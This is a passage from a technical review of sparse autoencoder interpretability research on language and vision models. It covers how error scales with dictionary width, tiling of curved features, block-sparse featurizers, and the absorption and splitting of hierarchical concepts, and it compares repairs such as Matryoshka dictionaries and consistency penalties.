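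Zaher and colleagues expected error to fall more slowly with width in layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension, and it did. This alone would be weak evidence, because all these quantities change gradually from layer to layer, so almost any two of them will be correlated. They therefore left out a block of consecutive layers and the layers bordering it, fitted the relationship on the rest, and predicted the exponents in the missing block. Intrinsic dimension and curvature together explained 83 per cent of the variance in the exponents for the 2B model and 96 per cent for the 9B model. The best curve based only on a layer's depth explained 18 per cent for the 9B model, and for the 2B model all such curves did worse than guessing the average. A relationship fitted on either model explained at least 93 per cent of the variance in the other model's exponents.

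This is good evidence that geometry provides information beyond a smooth trend with depth, but weaker evidence about causes. After Zaher and colleagues fitted a flexible curve in depth to all the layers, geometry could not predict the residuals, nor could depth predict the residuals from a fit on geometry. Curvature and intrinsic dimension also rise and fall together in these models, so data from the real layers cannot separate their effects.

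To separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues constructed 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space. They chose the intrinsic dimension, between 4 and 16, independently of the curvature, and made 13 surfaces exactly flat. They then trained TopK dictionaries with k = 32 and between 256 and 4,096 latents on each surface, using the same stopping rule at every width. Among the curved surfaces with an intrinsic dimension of at least 7, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82 per cent of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9 per cent. For the error that remained at the largest width, curvature explained 51 per cent of the variation and intrinsic dimension 23 per cent. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat surfaces with an error below 0.002 per cent.

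The flat surfaces were easy to reconstruct partly because k was larger than their intrinsic dimension. A flat surface with 16 dimensions needs only 32 latents, one for each direction and one for its opposite, and at most 16 are active at once. Flat data with more dimensions than k can be very hard to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with k = 32 on random Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, which is flat but has no structure to exploit. The error fell with an exponent of about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small, which also have 768 dimensions. Halving the error takes about 14 times the width at an exponent of 0.26 and more than 30 million times the width at 0.04.

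Both experiments are relevant to the error floor in real models. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, possibly including pure noise, and that the less structured components produce the apparent floor. Curvature could also produce a floor, even in activations with no noise.

Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor for only six real layers, three in each model, because the other layers have dictionaries of just two widths. Within each model, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher fitted floors. The orderings would match in both models by chance about one time in 36, and they call the result suggestive.

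The widest Gemma Scope dictionaries may also have been trained on too few tokens. Google trained dictionaries with up to 16,000 latents on 4 billion tokens, most of the wider ones on 8 billion, and those with a million latents on 16 billion. If the number of tokens needed grows with width as it did for GPT-4, the widest should have had about 60 billion. Their errors are probably larger than those of fully trained dictionaries of the same width, which makes the curve flatten too early and raises the fitted floor. Zaher and colleagues dropped measurements that were inconsistent with their formula, such as those where error rose with width, and most of the dropped measurements came from the two largest widths. Engels and colleagues also fitted their curve to Gemma Scope dictionaries, so part of their 18.6 per cent may be due to too little training.

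### Why a fitted floor is not a proved one

Gao and colleagues did not expect to find a floor, because a large enough autoencoder can reconstruct its input perfectly. They scale every activation to length one, so all activations lie on a sphere. Suppose a TopK dictionary with k = 1 has latent directions spread densely over that sphere, and each latent has the same encoder and decoder direction. The latent closest to the activation then has the highest reading, and the only reconstruction error comes from the small angle between them. Adding latents can make this angle arbitrarily small, even though the encoder computes its code in a single pass. The true floor for this design is therefore zero, and B(k) can describe the error only over a limited range of widths.

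The dictionary in this argument is impossible to build. If activations could point anywhere in 768 dimensions, keeping every error to 10 per cent or less would take more than 10^383 latents. Like the lookup table in Dorrell's analysis, such a dictionary would also be useless for interpretation. The argument assumes that only the k latents with the highest pre-activations fire. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU latents, each of which fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, regardless of the other latents, so the proof does not directly apply. It is not known whether the error of its dictionaries has a true floor.

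Zaher and colleagues argue informally in an appendix that curvature leaves some error even with infinitely many latents if k is too small for the active latents to follow the bend, because any k latents span a flat space. This does not establish a floor, because different parts of the surface can use different latents. As the latents become denser, each has to cover a shorter stretch, and the error from curvature shrinks. On a circle with k = 1, ten evenly spaced latents leave an error of at most 9.5 per cent, and a hundred leave at most 0.1 per cent. In their conclusion, Zaher and colleagues claim more cautiously that the error grows with curvature and that extra width reduces it only slowly at the sizes people can train. They leave the limit of infinite width open.

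The measurements can't settle the matter either, because the earlier problem of two curves fitting the same points also arises with real dictionaries. Let m be the width divided by 16,384, and compare Engels and colleagues' fit with this curve, which has no floor:

0.25 m^(−0.04) + 0.061 m^(−0.515)

The first term falls at the rate that Gao and colleagues measured for Gaussian noise. This curve and the published fit differ by at most 0.1 percentage points between 16,384 and one million latents, but one levels off at 18.6 per cent and the other eventually reaches zero.

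The choice of formula also changes the estimated rate of improvement. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B where Zaher and colleagues could fit both versions, the exponent was between 0.38 and 0.40 with a floor in the formula and between 0.12 and 0.23 without one. By a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, the version with a floor did better than three more complicated formulas at five of the six layers. This supports using it to summarise the measured range, but the criterion would reject a slowly falling term that the data cannot distinguish from a constant, even if that term were real.

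Both curves predict small gains over the next few doublings of width, so the choice between them hardly matters for forecasts in that range. Their predictions gradually diverge after that. At 16 million latents, the published fit predicts 20.0 per cent unexplained variance and the curve without a floor predicts 19.1. At a billion latents, the figures are 19.0 and 16.1. Researchers could therefore begin to distinguish the curves by training a set of dictionaries with up to 16 million latents, each to convergence, if their measurements were accurate to a few tenths of a percentage point.

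## Curved features divided among many latents

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better, but some of its extra latents may only divide up features that a narrower dictionary already covered. This can happen when a feature has more than one dimension. For example, language models represent the days of the week as directions arranged in a circle in calendar order. SAEs tend to cover such a circle with many latents that each respond to a small part of it, a pattern researchers call tiling.

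### Why an SAE tiles a circle

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius one around zero. Because latent activations can't be negative, a dictionary needs at least three latents to reconstruct every point, such as three pointing 120 degrees apart. Four latents pointing north, east, south and west also work, with two active for a point to the north-east.

Adding latents lowers the penalty on activation size. A point halfway between two latents takes more total activity to reconstruct than a point along one of them, so the penalty falls as the latents get closer together. For exact reconstruction, the average penalty over the circle is 1.27λ with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05λ with eight and 1.006λ with 24. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and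 found the same pattern, with the loss continuing to fall slightly until there were dozens of latents, each firing on a short arc.

A fixed penalty for each active latent has a similar effect. At 0.04 per latent, reconstructing the north-east point exactly with two latents incurs a penalty of 0.08. With 24 latents, the nearest one is never more than 7.5 degrees away, so using it alone gives a loss of 0.04 plus an average squared error of about 0.006. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that tiling is the predictable optimum when an objective counts every latent separately. That makes tiling a failure of the objective rather than a limitation of single directions, since four of them can represent the whole circle.

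### Seven days or a continuous ring

Tiling matters less if the model never uses the positions between the latents. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days and moved activations around it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's outputs changed little near each weekday and rapidly between weekdays.

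They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between days on the ring. Adding a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large movement out of the plane of the ring changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it.

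If weekdays are seven separate states, one latent per day describes them accurately, though it omits their order. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are discrete anyway, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that moving activations between colours or temperatures at layer 19 changes the same model's outputs smoothly. But Gupta and colleagues saw smooth changes even for weekdays when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, so smoothness alone is weak evidence that a feature is continuous.

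### Common curved features can crowd out rare ones

Latents that tile one feature are not available for others. Michaud and colleagues estimated how much this matters with a model, adapted from work on neural scaling, that treats training as dividing N latents among features. It assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features lie at right angles. The average loss is then a sum over features:

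loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it receives, and Lᵢ is its remaining loss. Features are in order of frequency, which falls as i^(−(1+α)).

If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, a second latent for the same feature gains nothing. The best dictionary gives one latent to each of the N most common features. For a curved feature, every further latent helps a little. If the loss on each feature falls as n^(−β), the best allocation gives feature i a number of latents proportional to i^(−γ), where γ = (1+α)/(1+β). There are two regimes:

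- If β is larger than α, the gains from tiling run out quickly, and the number of features found grows in proportion to N.
- If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Multiplying the number of latents by ten then multiplies the number of features found by only about 5.4, and multiplying it by a thousand yields about 160 times as many features. The most common feature takes up roughly 30 per cent of a very wide dictionary. The loss still falls as a smooth power law, so the problem would not show up in a scaling curve.

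A single curved feature can take up most of a dictionary's latents. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made only the most common feature curved, with α at 0.5 and β far below it. A dictionary of 100 million latents learned only 3 million features, so about 97 per cent of its latents went to the curved one.

Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this regime, and their estimates of the exponents are rough. Scaling laws for language models suggest an α between 0.07 and 0.34, if features are the units that those laws reflect. SAEs trained on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. With these values, an SAE with ten times as many latents would learn between 6.1 and 9.6 times as many features, so the harm could be anywhere from almost nothing to considerable.

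They also measured how quickly firing frequency falls with rank among Gemma Scope latents. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This looks like a mistake, because the slope in their own formula is −(1+α), which would make α negative and tiling harmless. But the corrected figure doesn't establish that tiling is harmless, because tiling itself flattens the curve by splitting a common feature among latents that each fire less often.

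Their best evidence against the harmful regime comes from features that vary in strength. When every point on a sphere was equally far from zero and the sphere had enough dimensions, SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the distance from zero varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Real features also vary in strength. In Gupta and colleagues' prompts, for instance, an even split between two weekdays reduced the distance from the centre by 21 to 27 per cent, though distances varied much more in the artificial data.

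Heavy tiling of a feature with few dimensions should also produce many nearly parallel latents, but Michaud and colleagues found few in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents nearly parallel to a neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined closely, these neighbours were all dead. This check would miss heavy tiling of a feature with many dimensions, because such a feature has room for thousands of latents that aren't nearly parallel.

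### Capture, shattering and dilution in Llama 3.1

Bhalla and colleagues studied how trained SAEs represent known curved features and distinguished three outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs the whole feature, and the group has no more latents than the feature's subspace has dimensions. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the feature with almost no overlap. In dilution, the groups of active latents overlap heavily, but no small group can reconstruct the whole feature. The limit on the number of latents in capture is slightly too strict for a circle centered at zero, which lies in two dimensions but needs three non-negative latents.

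They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: ReLU with a size penalty, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the number of dimensions in the layer. The sparsity of the ReLU SAEs depended on the penalty weight, and the other SAEs had 64, 128 or 256 active latents per token. They analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance.

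For each feature, they selected latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well past the feature's number of dimensions, so the SAEs were diluting each feature across many latents rather than capturing it in a few. In the feature for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit, firing once every ten years, and others responded to the decade. One can read the year from these latents, but their activations don't indicate that they belong to one ordered feature.

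The published curve averages over features and SAE designs, so it doesn't show whether dilution gets better or worse with width. These SAEs were also trained on only 500 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope, and longer training might remove some of the redundancy.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder will capture a feature of k dimensions if the reconstruction error is low, some group of k latents spans the feature's subspace, and the cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.2 for three dimensions. Tiling breaks the last condition because neighbouring latents point in similar directions. Even with only eight latents on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

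### Which shapes each encoder can pick out

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that every SAE design presupposes a certain geometry. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. If the days of the week lie on a circle around zero, a flat boundary can cut off the short arc for Wednesday, so one latent can detect that day. But any flat boundary with the whole circle on one side also has the centre on that side, where the feature is absent, so one latent can't detect days of the week in general.

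A TopK encoder without offsets selects latents by the activation's angle, not its length, so it can isolate concepts that differ in angle. But it activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits the data only if all concepts have the same number of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues found in both artificial data and real activations that SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the geometry of their encoders.

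These regions may explain why features that vary in strength stopped attracting latents in Michaud and colleagues' tests. Suppose a ReLU latent's threshold lets it fire only within 15 degrees of its direction at strength 1. At strength 2 it fires within 61 degrees, and at strength 0.9 it doesn't fire at all, so narrow tiles work at only one strength. A TopK encoder without offsets would select the same nearest latent at any strength. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU encoders on these shapes, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK.

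Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, for concepts that flat boundaries can't separate and that differ in dimension. When Bhalla and colleagues trained it on Llama, it explained only about 62 per cent of the variance. SpaDE is one of several methods that reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of landmark points. Bhalla and colleagues show that when several features add together, each landmark represents a particular combination of them, so these methods can't recover the features individually.

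### Grouping latents by when they fire

Another approach keeps the tiled dictionary and tries to group the latents afterwards. Comparing their directions works poorly, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded which latents were active on each token and fitted an Ising model to these firing patterns. The model gives each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if they tend to fire together and negative if they tend not to, after accounting for how often each fires and for the influence of the other latents. Latents that tile a feature tend not to fire together, so a strong negative coupling, like a strong positive one, suggests that two latents belong together.

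In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, the couplings clearly separated the three features, and so did simply measuring how often latents fired together. On a whole dictionary, the method recovered temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new group of latents for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

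Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested grouping latents on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them curved. They scored each method by how much of a feature's variance the best-matching unit reconstructed. An ordinary SAE scored 0.36, and two methods of grouping its latents raised this to 0.60 and 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped scores fell to 0.41 and 0.59, because latents from different features then also fire together. They also tried grouping on SAEs for vision models, including with Ising-style couplings, and report no great success.

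### Dictionaries built from blocks

Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers change the dictionary by replacing each latent with a block of several directions. An active block outputs a point in the space its directions span, with coordinates that can be positive or negative. In two of the three designs, the encoder keeps the k blocks with the largest outputs. The objective limits the number of active blocks, so a feature can vary within a block without adding to the penalty. If the penalty is 0.04 per active block, one two-dimensional block reconstructs every point on the circle for a penalty of 0.04, and tiling no longer reduces the penalty.

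On artificial data, Fel and colleagues found that single blocks reconstructed 93 to 97 per cent of a feature's variance, compared with 53 per cent for an SAE. On a very similar benchmark, Jerpelea and Ananthram measured 77 per cent for blocks and 36 per cent for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Fel and colleagues reported each design at its best setting from a sweep, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies. The blocks' score did not fall when features occurred together. A block is a set of directions that the objective counts as one unit, so these results are further evidence that single directions are not a structural limit.

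Training still split some features between blocks, usually two, each covering different dimensions of the feature. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and allowing more active blocks made the problem worse. But across ten runs that differed only in random seed, every feature ended up in a single block at least once, so the splitting looks largely like a training failure. Jerpelea and Ananthram then changed the selection rule so that blocks with overlapping directions compete for a feature until one wins it permanently. This raised the share of curved features that were well recovered from 77 to 90 per cent.

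Blocks of equal size also bring back the assumption that all features have the same number of dimensions. With three-dimensional blocks, up to three unrelated straight features ended up in one block. Jerpelea and Ananthram calculated that a mixture of block sizes could reach a lower loss, but none of the four training methods they tried found that solution.

The results on real vision models are mixed. For DINOv3, an image model, Fel and colleagues counted the bits needed to specify the active blocks, their values and the remaining error. Their main design needed the fewest bits with blocks of two to four dimensions, and blocks used only about three dimensions on average even when they had 16 available. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, individual neurons and SAE latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations, while one 16-dimensional block stayed active across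 all orientations. Although orientation is a single angle, it took six of the block's dimensions to account for 89 per cent of its variation, so a three-dimensional block could not have held the whole feature. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained blocks on DINOv3 and another image model, CLIP, most features were still spread over several blocks.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports that blocks also capture the geometry of robot-control models better than SAEs do. Other researchers have proposed a related design, SMixAE, for language models. SMixAE recovered 71 per cent of a feature's variance on Fel and colleagues' artificial data, and 85 per cent once Fel's team allowed negative coordinates and used their own rule for selecting blocks. Fel and colleagues doubt that blocks in their present form will suit language,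 and expect features with a hierarchical or temporal structure to need a different kind of unit.

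## Concepts split and absorbed as dictionaries widen

Ordinary SAEs handle hierarchical concepts poorly, even when every feature is a single direction. Concepts are hierarchical when one implies another, as being a labrador implies being a dog, or being the word "short" implies starting with S. As a dictionary gets wider, its latent for the general concept can split into several narrower latents. The general latent can also remain but stop firing wherever a more specific latent fires, which is called absorption. Both problems tend to get worse as dictionaries grow, while reconstruction error falls.

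Splitting is often harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one latent for words that begin with a capital L and another for those that begin with a lower-case l. To detect both, one can use the two latents together. Absorption is harder to notice, because the examples that activate the general latent most strongly all fit its description. It is also harder to repair, because the cases the general latent misses may be scattered over many latents that each cover a single word.

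### The word that the S latent missed

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling, where the right answers are known. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then searched Gemma Scope SAE dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent most similar to each probe. In every dictionary, the latents detected first letters less well than the probes did.

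In one layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, where 1 means it fires on every S word and nothing else. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe can detect the S in that activation and the model can spell the word, so the information is present. Another latent, 1085, fires on "short" and its variants.

To find out where the model was getting the S, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero on that token and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. When they removed the probe's S direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test on what remained, the effect disappeared. So the S information was in latent 1085, even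 though its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe. That is about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

This is good causal evidence, but it concerns one word in one dictionary. To count such cases more widely, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate, which is the share of the words correctly classified by the probe that are absorbed. One of these words counts as absorbed if all the main latents for its letter are inactive and one other latent, which must point at least slightly in the probe's direction, clearly has the largest effect when set to zero. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. They also found absorption in SAEs, including TopK SAEs, that they trained for two other small language models.

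Karvonen and colleagues (2025) applied the SAEBench tests to more than 200 dictionaries. Shi and colleagues report that, in these tests, widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every SAE design but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka SAEs.

The rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out words whose first letter is spread over several absorbing latents, and words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the original token has little effect. Chanin and colleagues describe a variant that works at every layer by measuring how much each latent adds along the probe's direction, but it lacks the original metric's causal evidence.

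Spelling is also an unusual subject. Each S word is a specific case of "starts with S", and dictionaries have many latents for individual words. Rates varied widely even between letters, so they give little idea of how often a latent for deception, say, would miss an example. The experiment does show that a latent can look right on inspection and still miss some examples, which matters for anyone who wants to use latents as detectors.

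### Why absorption lowers the loss

In the earlier example of dogs and labradors, the dictionary with absorption had the lower penalty. A family of two-latent dictionaries from Chanin and colleagues shows how training can get there. Call the two feature directions p and c, both of length one and at right angles, so that the activation is p for any other dog, p + c for a labrador and zero for everything else. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

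| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dog latent | p − δc | p |
| Labrador latent | c | c + δp |

With a ReLU encoder and no offsets, the dog latent reads 1 for another kind of dog, the labrador latent reads 0, and the output is p. For a labrador, the dog latent reads 1 − δ and the labrador latent reads 1. The output is (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which is p + c. The reconstruction is therefore exact for every δ, and only the sparsity penalty depends on it. If 20 per cent of tokens are about other dogs and 10 per cent are about labradors, the average total activity is

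0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 − δ)

This falls steadily from 0.4 at δ = 0 to 0.3 at δ = 1, where the dog latent does not activate on labradors. Training can therefore reach full absorption in small steps that each lower the loss.

The calculation overstates the saving for most SAEs, because it lets the labrador latent's decoder direction grow to a length of √2. If decoder directions must have length one, the latent's activity on a labrador has to be √(1 + δ²) instead. The average activity is then 0.2 + 0.1 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still falls at every step, but only to 0.34. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that absorption lowers this penalty whatever the strengths of the two features. With a fixed penalty for each active latent, the length makes no difference. The average number of active latents stays at 0.4 until the dog latent stops firing on labradors, then drops to 0.3. In a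 TopK SAE, another latent can then be active in its place, which can reduce the error elsewhere.

Small trained SAEs behave as the derivation predicts. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data with four features at right angles. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two features. A BatchTopK SAE trained on a similar set of twelve features also showed absorption.

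Less regular hierarchies led to partial absorption. In one test, the specific feature appeared without the general one in 5 per cent of its occurrences, and the general latent's value fell from 1 to 0.67 when both features were present. In another test, the general feature varied in strength. An absorbing latent adds the two features in a fixed proportion, so the general latent had to fire weakly to correct the total. Partial absorption may be common, because many concepts in real text probably have exceptions and vary in strength, but the main absorption metric does not count it.

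As Shi and colleagues point out, the derivation compares only dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't prove that the best dictionary overall has absorption. Dorrell's theorem, which rules out a latent that fires only when another one does, fills this gap for an ideal dictionary with a size penalty. Dorrell also shows that splitting and absorption both replace a hierarchy with non-overlapping categories, which an optimal dictionary can contain. For example, splitting divides dogs into labradors, poodles and so on, while absorption divides them into labradors and all other dogs.

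If the objective causes absorption, longer training shouldn't remove it. Jin and colleagues doubled the training data from 500 million to one billion tokens for dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The absorption rate went from 19 to 21 per cent for BatchTopK and from 27 to 30 per cent for TopK. Each design had only one longer run, so these figures don't establish an increase, but they give no sign of improvement. They are weaker evidence against Tang and colleagues' view that absorption occurs where training gets stuck, because more data might not get it unstuck.

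### Splitting without more features to find

Training loss can favor a wider dictionary with finer latents even when the data contain no finer categories, though in a real model those latents may reflect distinctions the model makes. Makelov and colleagues (2024) gave an example in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their data came from two equally common round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so there were only two categories to find. They compared the best dictionary of two latents with a dictionary of 1,000 randomly generated latents. The random dictionary had the lower total loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) for every penalty weight up to about 7. The comparison assumed unlimited data, so overfitting can't explain the result.

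The likely reason is that the points in each cluster spread out in all 100 dimensions. Two latents can reconstruct the cluster centres but very little of the spread, while 1,000 random directions can reconstruct much more of it. The experimenters chose to count only the clusters as true features, and one could object that an SAE should also reconstruct the spread. But activations in real models may also contain components with little structure. The example shows that extra latents can lower the loss by reconstructing such components, so a lower loss in a wider dictionary is not evidence of more concepts.

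Makelov and colleagues also studied a task in which GPT-2 small must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The answer depends on the two names and on which of them comes first. They used labelled examples to build a dictionary by hand, which reconstructs each activation from three vectors, one for each name and one for the order. They also built a dictionary with a separate vector for each combination of name and order, so it needs only two vectors per activation. The two reconstructions agreed very closely.

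An objective that rewards sparsity would favour the second dictionary if it had room for the extra vectors. But the second dictionary has no single vector for the order of the names, so changing the order requires replacing both active vectors. In a trained SAE, Makelov and colleagues found the order spread over at least ten latents, most of which fired on small, separate groups of prompts with no obvious meaning. Shi and colleagues know of no study showing that such latents have distinct roles in the model.

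Splitting doesn't have to stop at a natural level of detail, because its limit is the lookup table in Dorrell's analysis, which has one latent for each training activation. The width a researcher chooses therefore partly determines how finely the dictionary divides concepts.

### Narrow dictionaries and hedging

A dictionary that is too narrow produces the opposite error. Suppose the dictionary in the dog example has only one latent, and ignore the penalty and the constant offset. If the latent points along the dog direction, it misses the labrador component on 10 per cent of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the latent 22.5 degrees towards the labrador direction lowers the error to 0.059, the lowest possible with one latent, but the latent then adds some of the labrador direction to the reconstruction of every dog.

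Researchers call this hedging, and it can affect any features that tend to occur together, not only a general concept and its special cases. Dorrell proves a version of it for hierarchies. If an optimal dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include part of the labrador direction, even when the model represents dogs and labradors at right angles.

The squared error causes hedging, so a weaker sparsity penalty would not remove it. Adding a labrador latent would remove it, but training can then lower the penalty by stopping the dog latent from activating on labradors. A wider dictionary therefore has less hedging and more absorption. Concepts in language come at many levels of detail, and a dictionary of any practical width will probably have latents for some special cases and not for others, so it can have both errors at once in different parts of the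 same hierarchy.

### Too few or too many active latents

The number of latents active on each token, L0, has a similar effect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that a dictionary with too few active latents tends to mix correlated features. If two features are present and only one latent can fire, the error is lower when that latent points partly towards both. They also found that too many active latents allow a different kind of mixing. In the dog example, when two latents can fire without an added penalty, one latent for dog and another for the sum of dog and labrador reconstruct everything exactly, so the reconstruction error does not favour learning the separate directions.

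Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that many commonly used dictionaries have an L0 that is too low. The spelling experiments offer some support for this. First-letter latents in sparse dictionaries rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, while those in dense dictionaries missed fewer but fired on more wrong words. The best balance between these errors was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter the model gave by turning off one letter's latent and turning on another's. This worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150, and better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. An L0 of 32 active latents, a common setting in published work, is below two of these three ranges.

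There may not be a single correct L0, however. The best L0 differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with known features, where the latents' directions were most accurate at one L0 and their firing at another. Raising L0 can reduce absorption and missed examples, but it also increases false alarms.

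### How four repairs compare

Since the objective causes absorption, the proposed repairs change either the objective or the dictionary's structure. Jin and colleagues compared three of them with ordinary BatchTopK dictionaries, using 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active on each token:

| | BatchTopK | Orthogonality penalty | Consistency penalty | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption, Gemma 2 2B | 19.1% | 8.2% | 6.6% | 3.6% |
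| Absorption, Llama 3 8B | 14.7% | 9.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Prediction score, Gemma 2 2B | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| Similarity between latents, Gemma 2 2B | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Dead latents, Gemma 2 2B | 0.1% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The prediction score is 1 if replacing activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it does as much damage as deleting the activations. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's. The Gemma figures are averages over five training runs, except for the share of dead latents. Jin and colleagues developed the consistency penalty and also trained the dictionaries they compared it with, so they may have tuned those dictionaries less carefully.

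Jin and colleagues describe their method as the best of these on absorption, but their figures show Matryoshka doing better on both models in the table. The consistency penalty did better on a third model, Qwen3-8B, where the absorption rate was under 1 per cent even for BatchTopK. That low rate suggests the Gemma results may not be typical, since the problem may be much smaller in some models or layers, or the test may detect less of it there.

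### Penalties on similar latents

The orthogonality penalty, from the OrtSAE design of Korznikov and colleagues (2025), discourages latents from having similar directions. At full absorption, the labrador latent in the earlier example has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the dog latent, compared with 0 when the two are separate. Penalising this similarity can outweigh the benefit of absorption. The main drawback in Jin and colleagues' tests was more dead latents.

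The consistency penalty also depends on how latents fire across many tokens. For each latent, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared values over a batch. It adds this to the same quantity for the latent with the most similar direction, then multiplies the total by the square of the similarity. In a batch of 100 tokens with 10 labradors and 20 other dogs, separate latents give a sum of √30 + √10, or about 8.6. Full absorption, with directions of length one, gives √20 + √20, or about 8.9. The sum therefore favours separate latents, whereas the ordinary penalty favours full absorption.

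Minimising the sum alone would not eliminate absorption. In this example, the sum is lowest, at about 8.3, when absorption is partial (δ = 0.41). Multiplying by similarity pushes further towards separate latents, because the penalty is zero when their directions are at right angles. Jin and colleagues checked absorbing pairs in a trained dictionary and found that in 88 per cent of them, absorption was advanced enough that minimising the sum would reduce it.

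A stronger penalty reduced absorption further but eventually damaged the reconstruction. In single runs on Gemma, doubling the penalty's weight lowered absorption from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent and the prediction score from 0.963 to 0.952. Applying the penalty to all pairs of latents, instead of only the nearest neighbours, lowered absorption to 2.6 per cent and the prediction score to 0.944. The latents also became more similar to one another than those in the ordinary dictionary.

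Both penalties use similarity to identify latents that should be separate. But some distinct features may have similar directions, such as neighbouring positions on a curved feature, and pushing their latents apart would make the dictionary less accurate. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk for their method. Absorption can also occur without much similarity. The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, because most of its direction represented other things about the word. If its similarity to the main S latent was equally low, the consistency penalty would have multiplied the sum by only about 0.014. This may be one reason these penalties leave more absorption than Matryoshka does on Gemma.

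### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

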